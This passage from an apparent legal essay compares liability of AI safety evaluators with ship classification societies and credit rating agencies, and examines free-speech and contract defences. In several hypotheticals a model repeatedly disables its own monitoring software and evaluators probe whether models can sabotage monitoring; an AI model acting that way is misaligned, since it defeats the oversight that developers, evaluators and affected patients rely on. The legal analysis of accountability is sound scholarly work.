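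The judges gave more weight to who controlled the ship. Sundance had converted it and was responsible for maintaining it, and under maritime law an owner cannot pass on the duty to provide a seaworthy ship. The judges compared Sundance to a driver who causes a crash and then sues the authority that issued the driving licence.

Comparing the size of a claim with the fee is a weak argument against liability to outsiders. A fee is some evidence of the risk that two contracting parties agreed to share, but the hospital patients made no such agreement. The comparison would also produce an odd result for an unpaid evaluator such as METR, because any claim would be out of proportion to a fee of zero.

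The Second Circuit said that a suit by an injured third party who had relied on a certificate would be different. It cited *Glanzer*, the bean-weighing case, and *Ultramares*, which is less apt because only the fraud claim survived there.

The reasoning would help an AI evaluator sued by the developer it had reviewed, because the developer built the model and already had the incident logs. The Second Circuit also considered the purpose of the work, as the Canadian judges did in *Livent*. It regarded a class certificate as merely a way for an owner to get the insurance rates available to classed ships.

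### The buyer the society knew about

The *Speeder* was a fast aluminium ferry that had been out of service in Japan since 1998. Otto Candies, an American company, agreed to buy it on condition that NKK first restored its class with no outstanding recommendations. NKK issued the certificate in January 2000. When the ship reached Alabama, an ABS surveyor found a cracked hull fitting, leaks, missing bilge pumps and corroded fuel-line connections that could have caused a fire. Repairs cost $328,096.43.

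The classification society Nippon Kaiji Kyokai (NKK) had to pay a ship's buyer for defects in the ship. In *Otto Candies, L.L.C. v. Nippon Kaiji Kyokai Corporation* (2003), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Texas and Louisiana, applied section 552 of the Restatement. NKK had never dealt directly with the buyer, but a ship broker's letters showed that NKK knew about the sale and knew that it depended on NKK's certificate. An expert witness said that many of the defects were "open and obvious".

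The judges stressed that the exception was narrow. A society is liable for negligent misrepresentation only if it actually knows that its certificate is for the claimant's guidance. It is not enough that sailors, passengers, cargo owners or ship charterers may rely on the certificate. The judges worried, as Lord Steyn had, that wider liability would discourage societies from surveying old or damaged ships. They added that owners might take less responsibility for safety if someone else shared the blame.

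Two earlier cases that the Fifth Circuit discussed fit the same pattern. In one, a charterer recovered from ABS over an incorrect Suez Canal tonnage certificate that ABS had supplied for the charterer's benefit. In the other, a cargo owner lost to another society, Bureau Veritas, because there was no evidence that the owner had relied on the certificates.

The rule would treat the company that lost $40 million much as section 552 does on land, but it could treat injured people far more harshly. *Classification Societies and Limitation of Liability*, an article in the Tulane Law Review, argues that negligent misrepresentation is the only claim outsiders can bring against a society under American maritime law. If so, a drowned passenger's family would usually have no claim, while the apartment worker injured by an exploding extinguisher could take Underwriters' Laboratories to trial without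 having read its label. It is hard to see why the victim of a careless inspection should have fewer rights at sea. A court hearing a case about a hospital injury would not have to apply maritime law.

### Two oil spills, two results

The tanker *Prestige* sank off north-western Spain in November 2002 and polluted the coast. Spain sued ABS in New York for $1 billion over its surveys of the ship. According to Hughes Hubbard, the law firm that defended ABS, the case took more than seven years, including nearly five years of gathering evidence, before the trial judge dismissed it. She held that ABS would not be liable to Spain even if it had been reckless. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2012 on the narrower ground that Spain had not produced enough evidence of recklessness to justify a trial, so it did not need to decide whether ABS owed Spain a duty.

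A month later, in September 2012, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, the Cour de cassation, reached the opposite result over the *Erika*. The tanker had broken in two off Brittany in December 1999 while carrying fuel oil for the oil company Total. The Italian society Rina had renewed the ship's class, and the trial court found that the inspections for the renewal fell below the profession's standards. The Cour de cassation upheld Rina's conviction for causing pollution and its liability, alongside Total and others, to compensate the victims. An international convention directs most claims over oil spills to the shipowner, but the court held that Rina had lost any protection the convention might have given it by acting recklessly.

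Procedure may explain part of the difference. Victims in France can join a criminal case and claim damages there, using evidence the state has collected. Spain had to build its own case against ABS. People harmed by an AI model would face a similar problem in an American court, and much of the evidence they needed would be confidential.

### Can an inspector borrow a state's immunity?

A society that inspects a ship for a government may also argue that it shares the government's protection from lawsuits. ABS succeeded with a version of this argument in the *Sundancer* case. The ship flew the Bahamian flag, and a Bahamian statute gave immunity to anyone authorised to act under it, if they acted in good faith. The Second Circuit held that the immunity covered the statutory certificates but not the class certificate, which the owner needed for private purposes.

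The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98* sank in the Red Sea in February 2006, killing 1,097 people. Survivors and relatives of the dead sued Rina in Genoa, where it is based. Rina responded with a broader argument, that it had classified and certified the ferry on behalf of Panama and that an Italian court could not judge the acts of a foreign state.

In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this reasoning, although it left the final check of the facts to the court in Genoa. International law protects a state when it uses public powers that private parties do not have. Rina had worked for a fee under an ordinary contract with the shipowner. It checked the ferry against requirements that Panama chose and interpreted, and if Rina withdrew a certificate, the law, not Rina, stopped the ship from sailing. The work was not an exercise of public power just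 because Rina did it for a state and for the safety of passengers.

RINA (2020) responded that the ruling dealt only with the procedural question of which court had jurisdiction. That was correct, since a society without immunity may still have done nothing wrong. But without the ruling, the families might never have had a court consider whether RINA had been careless.

The court in Genoa later appointed three experts, who filed their report in 2024. *Negligence by Rina* (Preve, 2026) reports that they found negligent checks and improperly issued certificates. According to an Arabic version of the article, *Negligenze del Rina* (2026), the experts wrote that Rina certainly did not make the ferry capsize, but that its negligence allowed dangerous management with a poor safety culture to develop. The experts' findings do not bind the judge, but the hospital patients would have to make a similar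 argument, that a careless reviewer let someone else's bad practice continue.

Under the European court's reasoning, an AI auditor that California registers or designates would have a weak claim to the state's immunity, because the developer would hire and pay it, other people would write most of the rules it applied, and it could not block a release. American courts do not have to follow that reasoning, and a legislature could grant immunity by statute, as the Bahamas did, but none of the 2026 audit laws does so.

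### Which reasons apply to AI?

The principle that the owner is primarily responsible is convincing against a developer that sues its own evaluator, but less so against anyone else. The patients can also sue the developer, but the law often holds two careless parties liable for the same damage, as Lord Lloyd's example of the ship repairer shows. Seaworthiness is also a very old duty with well-understood limits, while courts have barely begun to decide what a developer owes to strangers injured by its model.

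Lord Steyn's point about upsetting a bargain applies to the company. Suppose the company's contract with the developer caps damages at $1 million. If the company could recover the other $39 million from the nonprofit evaluator, the evaluator would in effect be insuring a risk that the company had accepted, perhaps in return for a lower price. The point doesn't apply to the patients, because they never accepted a cap.

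Insurance helps the nonprofit less than it helped NKK. A metal trader routinely insures its cargo, so the dispute over the *Nicholas H* was in effect about which insurer should pay. Patients do not buy insurance against a stranger's AI agents disabling their hospital. Health insurance might pay for their treatment but would not normally replace their lost earnings.

Serving a public purpose could help METR or Apollo argue against liability, but it would hardly help Accenture. The argument is weak even for a nonprofit, because a public role can also be a reason to impose a duty, as it was for the blood banks' association in *Snyder*.

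The worry that liability will make inspectors defensive may be more serious for AI than for ships. Classifying ships is NKK's business, and it could not refuse every risky survey without losing clients to its competitors. A nonprofit that reviews risk reports for free could stop at any time, and few other groups could replace it. An auditor hired under the Illinois law could charge more to cover the risk of liability. Still, neither the House of Lords nor the Fifth Circuit had data showing that liability drives inspectors away.

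These reasons support shielding the nonprofit from the company's claim much more than from the patients' claim. They would justify even less protection if insurers or large customers began to require a favourable AI review before doing business, as marine insurers require ships to be classed. An evaluator could then keep a model off much of the market by refusing approval, which is the kind of practical control that persuaded Lord Lloyd.

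### Limited repayment under Directive 2009/15

European law takes a middle course between full liability and immunity. Directive 2009/15 governs the societies that inspect ships for EU member states. Under its preamble, states should consider giving these societies reasonable legal safeguards, but immunity belongs to states alone and they cannot delegate it.

Under Article 5, if a court orders a state to compensate victims of a shipping accident and finds that the society caused the harm, the state can recover the society's share of the cost from it. For deliberate misconduct or gross negligence, the society must repay its full share. For negligent or reckless acts, the state may agree to cap the repayment at no less than €4 million for death and injury or €2 million for property damage.

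These limits apply between the state and the society. They do not give victims a direct claim against the society or cap one that national law already allows. The Directive did not apply to the *Al Salam* case, in which Rina had certified the ferry for Panama. The AI nonprofit would benefit from a similar scheme only if a legislature made the state pay victims first or applied the limit directly to their claims.

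With a direct limit of €4 million, a nonprofit with $20 million in assets could pay and stay open, whereas the $18 million award imagined earlier would nearly bankrupt it. The patients would have to recover the rest from the developer, so they would try to prove gross negligence, which removes the limit. They would argue that an evaluator that never opened the incident logs had skipped the most obvious part of its job.

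## Is a published safety verdict protected as free speech?

The nonprofit's three pages are speech on a matter of public concern, so the nonprofit may have a constitutional defence in the United States. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging freedom of speech, and American courts treat an award of damages for speech as government action. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, have relied on this defence more than most attesters. It worked well for ratings published to everyone, but less well after 2007, when investments with the highest grade, AAA, collapsed and the investors who had bought them sued the agencies.

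### Actual malice and opinion

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama city commissioner sued over errors in a newspaper advertisement about the treatment of civil rights protesters. The US Supreme Court held that a public official cannot recover damages for a false statement about official conduct without proving *actual malice*. A publisher acts with actual malice if it knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, regardless of spite. Under later decisions, a publisher is reckless only if it seriously doubted what it published. Failing to check is not enough by itself, though deliberately avoiding the truth can be.

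A separate rule protects opinions. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), a newspaper column had said that everyone who attended a wrestling meet knew in their hearts that a coach lied when he later testified about it under oath. The Supreme Court held that calling the column opinion did not protect it, because someone who writes "in my opinion Jones is a liar" implies knowledge of facts that show Jones lied. A statement on a public matter gets full protection only if it contains or implies nothing that can be proved false in court. The column failed this test because a court could check the coach's testimony against transcripts.

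The nonprofit could therefore argue that nobody can prove its statement false or, failing that, that its staff honestly believed it.

There are two free speech arguments for protecting credit ratings. Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for Standard & Poor's, planned to argue that a bond rating is like an editorial, an educated guess about the future, according to Above the Law's *Floyd Abrams, Wall Street* (2009). The law professor Eugene Volokh told the House Financial Services Committee that rating agencies do not lose protection by making a profit or writing about business, since most newspapers are businesses too. He acknowledged some important exceptions.

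Orange County, California, which went bankrupt in 1994, sued S&P and argued that the ratings it had paid for were financial advice. The judge disagreed in April 1999. FindLaw reports that he treated the ratings as published speech on a public matter, even though the county had paid for them, and required the county to prove actual malice by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than most civil claimants have to meet.

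### A rating nobody asked for

In October 1993 a Colorado school district began selling new bonds. It had hired two other agencies to rate them and had not paid Moody's or given it current financial information. Less than two hours into the sale, Moody's published an article giving the district's debt a "negative" outlook. Buyers cancelled orders, and the district had to offer a higher interest rate, which it said cost $769,000. The district accused Moody's of punishing it for hiring competitors.

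Judge Henry, writing for the federal appeal court that covers Colorado, upheld the dismissal of the school district's suit in *Jefferson County School District No. R-1 v. Moody's Investor's Services, Inc.* (1999). Two analysts could agree on every fact about the district and still disagree about its creditworthiness because they weighed the facts differently. Moody's had named two causes of financial pressure, and the district disputed neither. Moody's alleged motive made no difference, because ill will does not remove an opinion's protection. The district also could not avoid the First Amendment by suing for interference with its contracts or for breach of competition law.

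Henry warned that calling its ratings "opinions" would not always protect Moody's. He compared the ratings to the opinions lawyers sell about who owns a piece of land, and thought an agency should not escape liability if parts of its rating were materially false.

Henry also reviewed earlier cases in which courts had protected harsh opinions because the speaker disclosed the facts behind them. One concerned a book review that accused an author of "sloppy journalism" and gave its reasons, so readers could look at the evidence and disagree. Readers of the nonprofit's statement can't check the evidence because the developer withheld it, and they will reasonably assume that the nonprofit saw facts that justify its verdict. The statement is therefore closer to "in my opinion Jones is a liar" than to the book review.

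### Public ratings and private ones

The school district sued over an article about itself. In the lawsuits over the energy company Enron, people who had lost money challenged ratings that were too favourable. Judge Harmon (2005), in *In re Enron Corporation Securities, Derivative & "ERISA" Litigation*, applied the actual malice rule there too, because the agencies had published the ratings nationally and the ratings concerned the creditworthiness of one of America's largest companies. This considerably extended *Sullivan*, which protects critics from the people they criticise. This ruling would help the nonprofit more than any other against the company that lost $40 million.

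The Supreme Court had already limited the protection for business information. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), an agency had sent a false credit report to five subscribers who had agreed not to pass it on. The Court held that the report did not concern a public matter and gave it no special protection.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York followed similar reasoning in *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co* (2009). The case concerned Cheyne, a $5.86 billion investment fund that borrowed by selling notes and invested partly in mortgage securities. Moody's and S&P gave its main notes the grade normally reserved for US government debt. According to The D&O Diary's *Rating Agencies First Amendment Defense Rejected in Subprime Suit* (2009), the agencies also helped to structure the notes and earned about $6 million, three times their usual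 fees. The investors alleged that these fees depended on the notes getting the desired ratings. Cheyne collapsed in 2007.

Judge Shira Scheindlin refused to apply the actual malice rule because the agencies had given the ratings to "a select group of investors" and not to the general public. She also rejected the opinion defence, reasoning that a speaker can be liable for an opinion if the speaker did not genuinely and reasonably believe it or if it had no basis in fact.

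The First Amendment scholar Martin Redish objected that a rating should not lose its protection because its audience is small. In *Ratings Agencies Motion for Reconsideration* (2012), filed in a related case, the agencies disputed that the group was select, since it contained thousands of institutions. Both objections have some merit. A private letter about a dangerous product can matter more to the public than a press release about a harmless one.

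The ruling also hurt the agencies less than it seemed to at the time, because only the fraud claims against them survived, and a claimant suing for fraud has to prove something close to actual malice anyway. The agencies and Morgan Stanley, which had sold the notes, settled in April 2013, shortly before trial, according to *Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank v. Morgan Stanley & Co. Inc*, a summary by the investors' lawyers, Robbins Geller.

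### CalPERS and the anti-SLAPP motion

The audience mattered more in California, where the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. CalPERS, the largest state pension fund in the United States, had put about $1.3 billion into notes from Cheyne and two similar funds. All three collapsed, and CalPERS estimated its losses at hundreds of millions of dollars, possibly more than $1 billion. It sued in July 2009.

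The agencies responded with a motion under California's *anti-SLAPP law*. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a weak case that someone brings mainly to punish or silence a speaker. The law lets a court throw out such a case early, in two steps:

1. The defendant shows that the claim arises from its speech on a public issue.
2. The claimant then has to show, with evidence, that the claim has at least minimal merit. If it cannot, the court strikes out the claim.

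The motion normally halts the exchange of documents between the parties, and a defendant who wins it can recover its legal fees. Defendants therefore have good reason to file one even when the claimant is a large pension fund that is clearly not suing to intimidate them.

In *California Public Employees' Retirement System v. Moody's Investors Service, Inc.* (2014), the California Court of Appeal held that the agencies passed the first step. Only large investors could buy the notes, but the ratings were still a public issue because many pensioners and smaller investors depended on those large investors. CalPERS then passed the second step, so its claim could proceed.

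Secrecy helped CalPERS show that the ratings were more than opinions. A former Moody's employee testified that the funds operated in a "shroud of secrecy" and that few people even within Moody's knew what the funds owned. Moody's chief executive had told Congress that investors in this market did not have enough information to do their own analysis. The judges concluded that the agencies had spoken from superior knowledge about the funds' present condition as well as their future. On that view, a rating can be a factual claim, and readers who cannot see the evidence behind it have good reason to trust it.

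An AI attester that reads withheld material is in much the same position as the rating agencies. But the court relied heavily on the fact that the agencies had set requirements for the funds' structure before rating them. A reviewer that only reads a finished risk report has not shaped the model, which may help its case.

The judges found Judge Scheindlin's reasoning persuasive but did not finally reject the actual malice defence. The agencies had also posted ratings on public websites and issued press releases, so it was unclear how private the ratings were, and the judges thought it too early to decide. Their ruling came nearly five years after CalPERS sued, even though the procedure was designed to end weak cases quickly.

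### What Dodd-Frank changed

Congress made it easier to sue rating agencies under federal securities law in the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. Section 933 made three changes:

- The enforcement and penalty provisions of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 now apply to statements by rating agencies in the same way as to statements by accounting firms and securities analysts.
- Ratings no longer count as "forward-looking statements", a category of predictions that gets extra protection from private suits under that Act.
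- Investors seeking damages under that Act can more easily get past the first stage of a case.

The third change concerns what an investor must put in the complaint. Investors suing for securities fraud normally have to give specific facts that strongly suggest the defendant had the required state of mind before they can demand its internal documents. Against a rating agency, it is now enough to give facts strongly suggesting that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts its own method relied on, or failed to have them reasonably verified by a competent source independent of the issuer. Checking a sample can be sufficient verification.

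Section 939G repealed Rule 436(g), which had kept credit ratings by officially recognised agencies from counting as expert material in a registration statement. The rule had exempted those agencies from the consent requirement and the section 11 liability that accountants face. After the repeal, the agencies refused to consent to the use of their ratings in registration statements.

Section 933 of Dodd-Frank changed what investors must put in a complaint under the 1934 Act, but not the state of mind they must eventually prove, so they still cannot sue under that Act over ordinary carelessness. The section also created no general right to sue over a bad rating. State negligence law, including its limits on who can claim, did not change.

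Congress could not repeal the First Amendment defence by statute. It has declared that the work of credit rating agencies is "fundamentally commercial in character" and that they should face the same standards of liability as auditors. A court could cite that declaration when deciding how much protection a rating deserves, but would not have to follow it.

None of this applies directly to AI evaluators. They never had an exemption like Rule 436(g), so section 939G removed no protection from them. If Congress extended the pleading rule in section 933 to evaluators, the developer's shareholders could base a complaint on evidence that an evaluator's staff knew the incident logs mattered and chose not to open them. The shareholders would not also have to give facts suggesting that the staff doubted the "low risk" verdict.

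### Without the First Amendment

An Australian court decided a similar dispute without an actual malice rule. The bank ABN Amro hired S&P to rate a complicated ten-year investment, the Rembrandt notes. Veeriah explains in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No. 5)* that the rating was meant to give potential investors S&P's expert opinion of the notes. According to Mondaq's *Rating Agency's Duty of Care to Investors Upheld in Australia*, S&P rated them AAA using only information from the bank, and let the bank print the rating in its marketing material.

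Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014) reports that in *ABN AMRO Bank NV v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), three appeal judges unanimously upheld a ruling that S&P had breached a duty of care to investors and had misled them. The investors did not have to prove that S&P knew its grade was wrong. CMS's *Australian court confirms rating agency owed duty of care to investors* says that sophisticated investors may find it harder to use the ruling, because they can assess risks themselves or pay someone to do it. CalPERS was a highly sophisticated investor, but its expertise was little use without the facts, and the same would be true of a large company buying access to an AI model.

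The European Union set a standard of fault for credit rating agencies between carelessness and actual malice. Article 35a of its regulation on these agencies, added in 2013, lets an investor or issuer claim damages if an agency breaks a listed rule intentionally or with gross negligence and the breach affects a rating. Investors must also show that they relied on the rating reasonably and with due care. An agency can limit this liability in advance only if the limit is reasonable and proportionate and national law allows it. Claimants also keep any wider rights they have under national law.

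Article 35a does not cover AI evaluators, but under a similar rule that did, the company would not have to prove that the nonprofit's staff doubted their own verdict. It could argue instead that ignoring an obvious source of evidence was grossly negligent.

### How the defence would work for the nonprofit

The nonprofit published its statement to everyone, on a question that concerns the public at least as much as Enron's credit did, so it is well placed to claim the protection of the actual malice rule. If it had sent the same statement only to a dozen hospital groups negotiating contracts, a court could treat the statement like the ratings in *Abu Dhabi*. If it had published the statement but also let the developer use it in sales documents, its position would fall between these two cases, as in *CalPERS*.

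The First Amendment therefore adds less protection against claims for financial losses than it first appears to. Under section 552, the company must show that the nonprofit meant to guide a limited group of buyers. Evidence of that intent also weakens the nonprofit's free speech defence, and without such evidence the company would probably lose even if the First Amendment didn't apply. Whether the company can recover would often depend on the First Amendment only under the foreseeability rule, which few courts now follow.

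Whether a verdict is protected depends less on the attester's fee than on the audience, as the Orange County case showed. But a fee that depends on a good verdict could help prove that the attester did not believe what it published, which is how the investors in *Abu Dhabi* used it.

Payment could also affect whether a state may require an evaluator to register. In *Mandatory Registration of Credit Rating Agencies* (2009), the US Justice Department advised that compulsory registration for rating agencies would be constitutional. The proposed requirement exempted publications that took no fees from the companies they rated. A nonprofit that publishes reviews for free would have a stronger constitutional objection to California's registration law than a paid auditor.

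The nonprofit's choice of words is likely to matter most. The table shows how four statements might fare.

| Statement | Could a court prove it false? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "We read all the incident logs" | Yes, from records of who opened them | No opinion defence, and staff who knew they had skipped some acted with actual malice |
| "The safeguard blocked 95% of our attacks" | Yes, from the test records | No opinion defence, but an honest counting error is not actual malice |
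| "The withheld material supports the developer's conclusion" | Partly, because it implies facts about what the material contains and what staff read | Uncertain |
| "We think the risk is low" | Rarely, unless it implies specific facts | Usually protected if the reasons are public, less clearly if they are secret |

Defining the grades would make the last statement easier to challenge. S&P defined AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to pay, and the California Court of Appeal cited this definition to support treating the rating as a claim about the funds' present condition. In the school district's case, "negative outlook" was too vague to be treated that way. An attester that explains exactly what it means by "low risk" is more useful to readers but gives up some of its legal protection. The law would therefore encourage vagueness, a bad incentive for anyone whose job is to inform the public.

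If the company sued in California, the nonprofit could file an anti-SLAPP motion, which would easily pass the first step. At the second step, the company would need evidence that the statement was false before it could demand the logs from anyone. CalPERS passed this step with help from former employees of Moody's and S&P. The company would probably need a similar insider from the nonprofit or the developer.

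The defence could make the most difference to the patients' claim, because the limits on claims for financial loss do not apply to them. It is also unclear whether they would have to prove actual malice. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. The federal appeal court for California held that the publisher had no duty to check the book, partly out of concern for free speech. In *Hanberry*, the court let a negligence claim proceed against Hearst, which had given its seal to a pair of shoes. *Hanberry* is the better comparison because the nonprofit did its own review and published the verdict under its own name, while the publisher in *Winter* had only printed someone else's work.

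### Should the defence apply at all?

The best argument for the actual malice rule is that evaluators make difficult judgments about a technology that experts disagree on. After an accident, almost any favourable verdict will look careless to a jury. A small organisation that could lose everything over an honest mistake may publish nothing, or only something too cautious to be useful. Gregory Husisian, a commentator whom Henry quoted without endorsing, made a similar argument about bond ratings. He thought society should rely on competition to keep rating agencies careful. There is a strong objection to relying on competition, because the Cheyne investors alleged that agencies competed for business by giving clients the ratings they wanted.

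The best case against it starts from the purpose of *Sullivan*, which was to stop officials from using lawsuits to silence their critics. The Supreme Court gave publishers less protection in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), which let states hold them liable for carelessly false statements about private individuals, partly because private individuals find it harder than officials and celebrities to answer back in public. The company and the patients are not trying to silence a critic, and they could not have answered the nonprofit because they never saw the evidence. Accountants also publish opinions on large companies that millions of people care about, yet courts have limited their liability through the rules on duty rather than by requiring actual malice.

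The objection is most convincing for statements about the attester's own work. An evaluator may need room to be wrong about whether a model is dangerous, but it can ask its staff whether they opened a set of logs. Holding it liable for careless mistakes about such facts would discourage very little speech that anyone needs.

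## What can a developer do to an evaluator who publishes bad news?

Now suppose the nonprofit does open the incident logs. It finds that the model repeatedly disabled its own monitoring software and publishes three pages concluding that the withheld material does not support the developer's "low risk" verdict. A customer cancels a $200 million contract and cites the report. If the developer sues over the accuracy of those pages, American free speech law gives the nonprofit strong protection. But the developer could bring several claims that do not depend on accuracy, and it can also hurt the nonprofit without going to court.

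| Claim | What the developer must prove | Does truth defeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false factual statement that damaged its reputation and, if it is a public figure, actual malice | Yes |
| Product disparagement | A false factual statement about the model, usually made knowingly or recklessly, and specific lost sales | Yes |
| Breach of a confidentiality agreement | A contract that it kept and the evaluator broke, and a resulting loss | No |
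| Trade-secret misappropriation | Valuable secret information, reasonable efforts to protect it, and wrongful acquisition, use or disclosure | No |
| Breach of terms of service | The same as for any other contract | No |
| Unauthorised computer access | Access that it had not authorised, and usually at least $5,000 of a qualifying kind of loss | No |

### Claims that the report is false

A developer can sue for defamation over statements that harm its reputation, such as "the developer hid these incidents," and for disparagement over statements that harm sales of its product, such as "the model disables its monitoring." A single report can contain both kinds of statement, so a developer would probably bring both claims.

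A leading AI developer would almost certainly count as a public figure in a dispute about the safety of its models, so it would have to prove actual malice to win a defamation suit. Unlike the company that lost $40 million in the original example, it owns the logs and can show them to a court. It would still have to prove what the nonprofit's staff believed, so it would demand their emails and drafts. If one of them had written "are we sure these weren't just crashes?" the night before publication, that message would help the developer even if a colleague had a good answer.

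Consumers Union, the nonprofit that publishes *Consumer Reports*, fought two of the most important American cases on product tests. In 1970 the magazine reviewed a Bose loudspeaker and wrote that the sound of individual instruments "tended to wander about the room". The trial judge found that the sound moved only along the wall between the speakers. He thought the engineer behind the review was too intelligent to have missed the difference, and ruled for Bose on its disparagement claim.

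In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Consumers Union, which Bose had sued over a loudspeaker review in its magazine. The reviewing engineer's poor choice of words did not prove that he knew his description of the sound was false. The Court also required appeal judges to examine the evidence of actual malice independently. An evaluator that calls an ambiguous event "sabotage" could rely on *Bose*. But the Court did not decide whether the actual malice rule applies to disparagement, because nobody had asked it to. Its ruling also came 14 years after the review.

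The second case went worse for Consumers Union. In 1988 *Consumer Reports* rated the Suzuki Samurai, a small off-road vehicle, "not acceptable" because it had tipped up in a test of sudden turns. Suzuki had evidence that the Samurai first completed the magazine's usual course without tipping, that an editor then said he would roll it himself if nobody else could, and that the testers changed the course. Consumers Union defended the change as a legitimate way to investigate a real danger. In *Suzuki v. Consumers Union* (2003), the federal appeals court for California held that a jury could find actual malice on this evidence. The parties settled in 2004 without payment. Consumers Union stood by its rating but said it had not meant to imply that the Samurai rolled over easily in routine driving.

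*Suzuki* should worry AI evaluators because they routinely change tests until something goes wrong. An evaluator that wants to know whether a model can ever sabotage its monitoring will try hundreds of set-ups, and its staff will be pleased when one works. A developer's lawyer could make their messages look like the editor's remark in *Suzuki*. The evaluator can protect itself by recording why it changed each test and by also publishing the tests that produced no sabotage. "The model disabled its monitoring in 3 of 400 runs" is much harder to attack than "the model disables its monitoring".

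*ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013) gives more protection to scientific conclusions. ONY and Chiesi sold competing drugs for the lungs of premature babies. Chiesi paid for a study of hospital records, and the resulting journal article reported a higher death rate among babies who had received ONY's drug. ONY sued, alleging that the authors had left out important data on how long the babies stayed in hospital. The federal appeals court for New York upheld the dismissal of ONY's claims. It reasoned that judges are badly placed to settle live scientific disputes, and that a conclusion drawn from genuine data cannot support a false advertising claim if the authors describe their data and methods accurately.

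If the nonprofit disputes the developer's reading of the logs, it can make the same argument, and it has a better claim to independence than researchers whose sponsor sold the competing drug. The condition about describing the data is harder for it to meet, because readers of its report cannot see the logs, while readers of the journal article could examine the method and publish a reply. A judge might therefore be less willing to leave the dispute to other experts. If the developer's own redactions caused the gaps, the nonprofit could fairly point that out.

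### Claims that do not depend on falsity

Evaluators with the best access have usually signed a confidentiality agreement. A developer that sues for breach of that agreement does not have to prove that any part of the report was wrong, or anything about the evaluator's state of mind.

Free speech law does not cancel a promise not to publish information. In 1982 Dan Cohen, who was helping a Republican campaign in Minnesota, gave two newspapers damaging court records about an opponent on the condition that they not name him. They named him anyway, and he lost his job. The Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991) that the First Amendment did not prevent him from recovering damages. Although the newspapers had printed only true information, the Court reasoned that they had accepted the restriction themselves.

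The nonprofit could argue that its conclusion reveals little of the confidential material. That argument would work for a sentence such as "the withheld material does not support the verdict", but less well for a description of what the model did to its monitoring software. The nonprofit could also ask the court to refuse to enforce the confidentiality promise on grounds of public policy. Courts do this fairly readily when a contract would conceal a crime, but their response is harder to predict when it would conceal a risk that is alarming but lawful.

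*Publication-review clauses* give the developer a say over the report before it appears. Some only let the developer comment on a draft. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions from METR, while SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval for whatever it publishes. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Database companies have used such clauses for decades. In the 1980s, David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, published tests that made Oracle's database look slow. Oracle's licence later forbade customers from publishing test results without the company's consent.

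Under an approval clause, an evaluator breaks the contract by publishing without permission, even if the report reveals no secret. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim in court that the book contained classified information, but in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court made him hand over his earnings from it. An AI developer has no comparable national security interest. A free report also has no earnings to hand over, so the developer would be more likely to ask for an order stopping publication. American judges hardly ever grant such an order against a critic, but they are more willing to when the critic has promised to stay silent.

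A developer with a veto over the evaluator's report will seldom need to sue. It can withhold approval of one paragraph until after the model's release, and the evaluator must then publish without the paragraph, wait, or break the contract. If the evaluator publishes without it, readers may never learn that anything is missing.

Trade-secret law offers a developer stronger remedies. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a court can award up to three times the damages for wilful and malicious misappropriation, and can make the loser pay the winner's legal fees. Training methods and the design of an unreleased model would probably qualify as secrets. The bare fact that a model disabled its monitoring is less likely to qualify because it is mainly embarrassing, though the developer would argue that competitors could profit from knowing which safeguards failed.

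In *Ford Motor Co. v. Lane* (1999), a federal judge in Michigan refused to stop a website owner from posting confidential Ford documents that employees had leaked to him. She refused partly because he had no confidentiality agreement with Ford. An embedded evaluator does have such an agreement, which comes with the access that makes its report valuable, and the agreement makes the report easier for the developer to suppress.

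### X Corp. and the limits of contract claims

Even an evaluator that never signs a confidentiality agreement must usually accept the developer's terms of service to use a model. Elon Musk's X Corp., formerly Twitter, used its terms against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies harmful content on social media. In February 2023 CCDH estimated that ten accounts Musk had reinstated would earn the platform up to $19 million a year in advertising. It had used an automated tool to collect, or "scrape", their posts, which X's terms prohibited. X also alleged that CCDH had borrowed another foundation's password to search X's data at Brandwatch, an analytics company.

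X claimed to have lost at least tens of millions of dollars because at least eight advertisers paused their spending after seeing CCDH's publications. It accused CCDH of cherry-picking data to make false claims, but sued for breach of X's terms, unauthorised computer access, interference with X's contract with Brandwatch, and inducing Brandwatch to break that contract. Because X did not sue for defamation, it did not have to prove that the reports were false or that CCDH knew they were false.

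The trial judge, Breyer (2024), dismissed the case in March 2024, writing in *X Corp v. Center for Countering Digital Hate, Inc., et al* that it was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He held that X could not use a contract claim to recover money it lost because of what CCDH published, since that would let it avoid the strict requirements of defamation law. He applied the same reasoning to the claims about Brandwatch's contract. Axios' *X's lawsuit against hate speech watchdog group tossed by judge* (2024) reported that he granted CCDH's anti-SLAPP motion and refused to let X rewrite its complaint.

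X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and other western states. The court heard the appeal on 30 September 2026 and had not ruled by early November, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*. The judges appeared sceptical of X's case. *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* (Atkins, 2026) reports that one judge questioned X's claim for contract damages and another doubted that the nonprofits could be liable for publishing true information.

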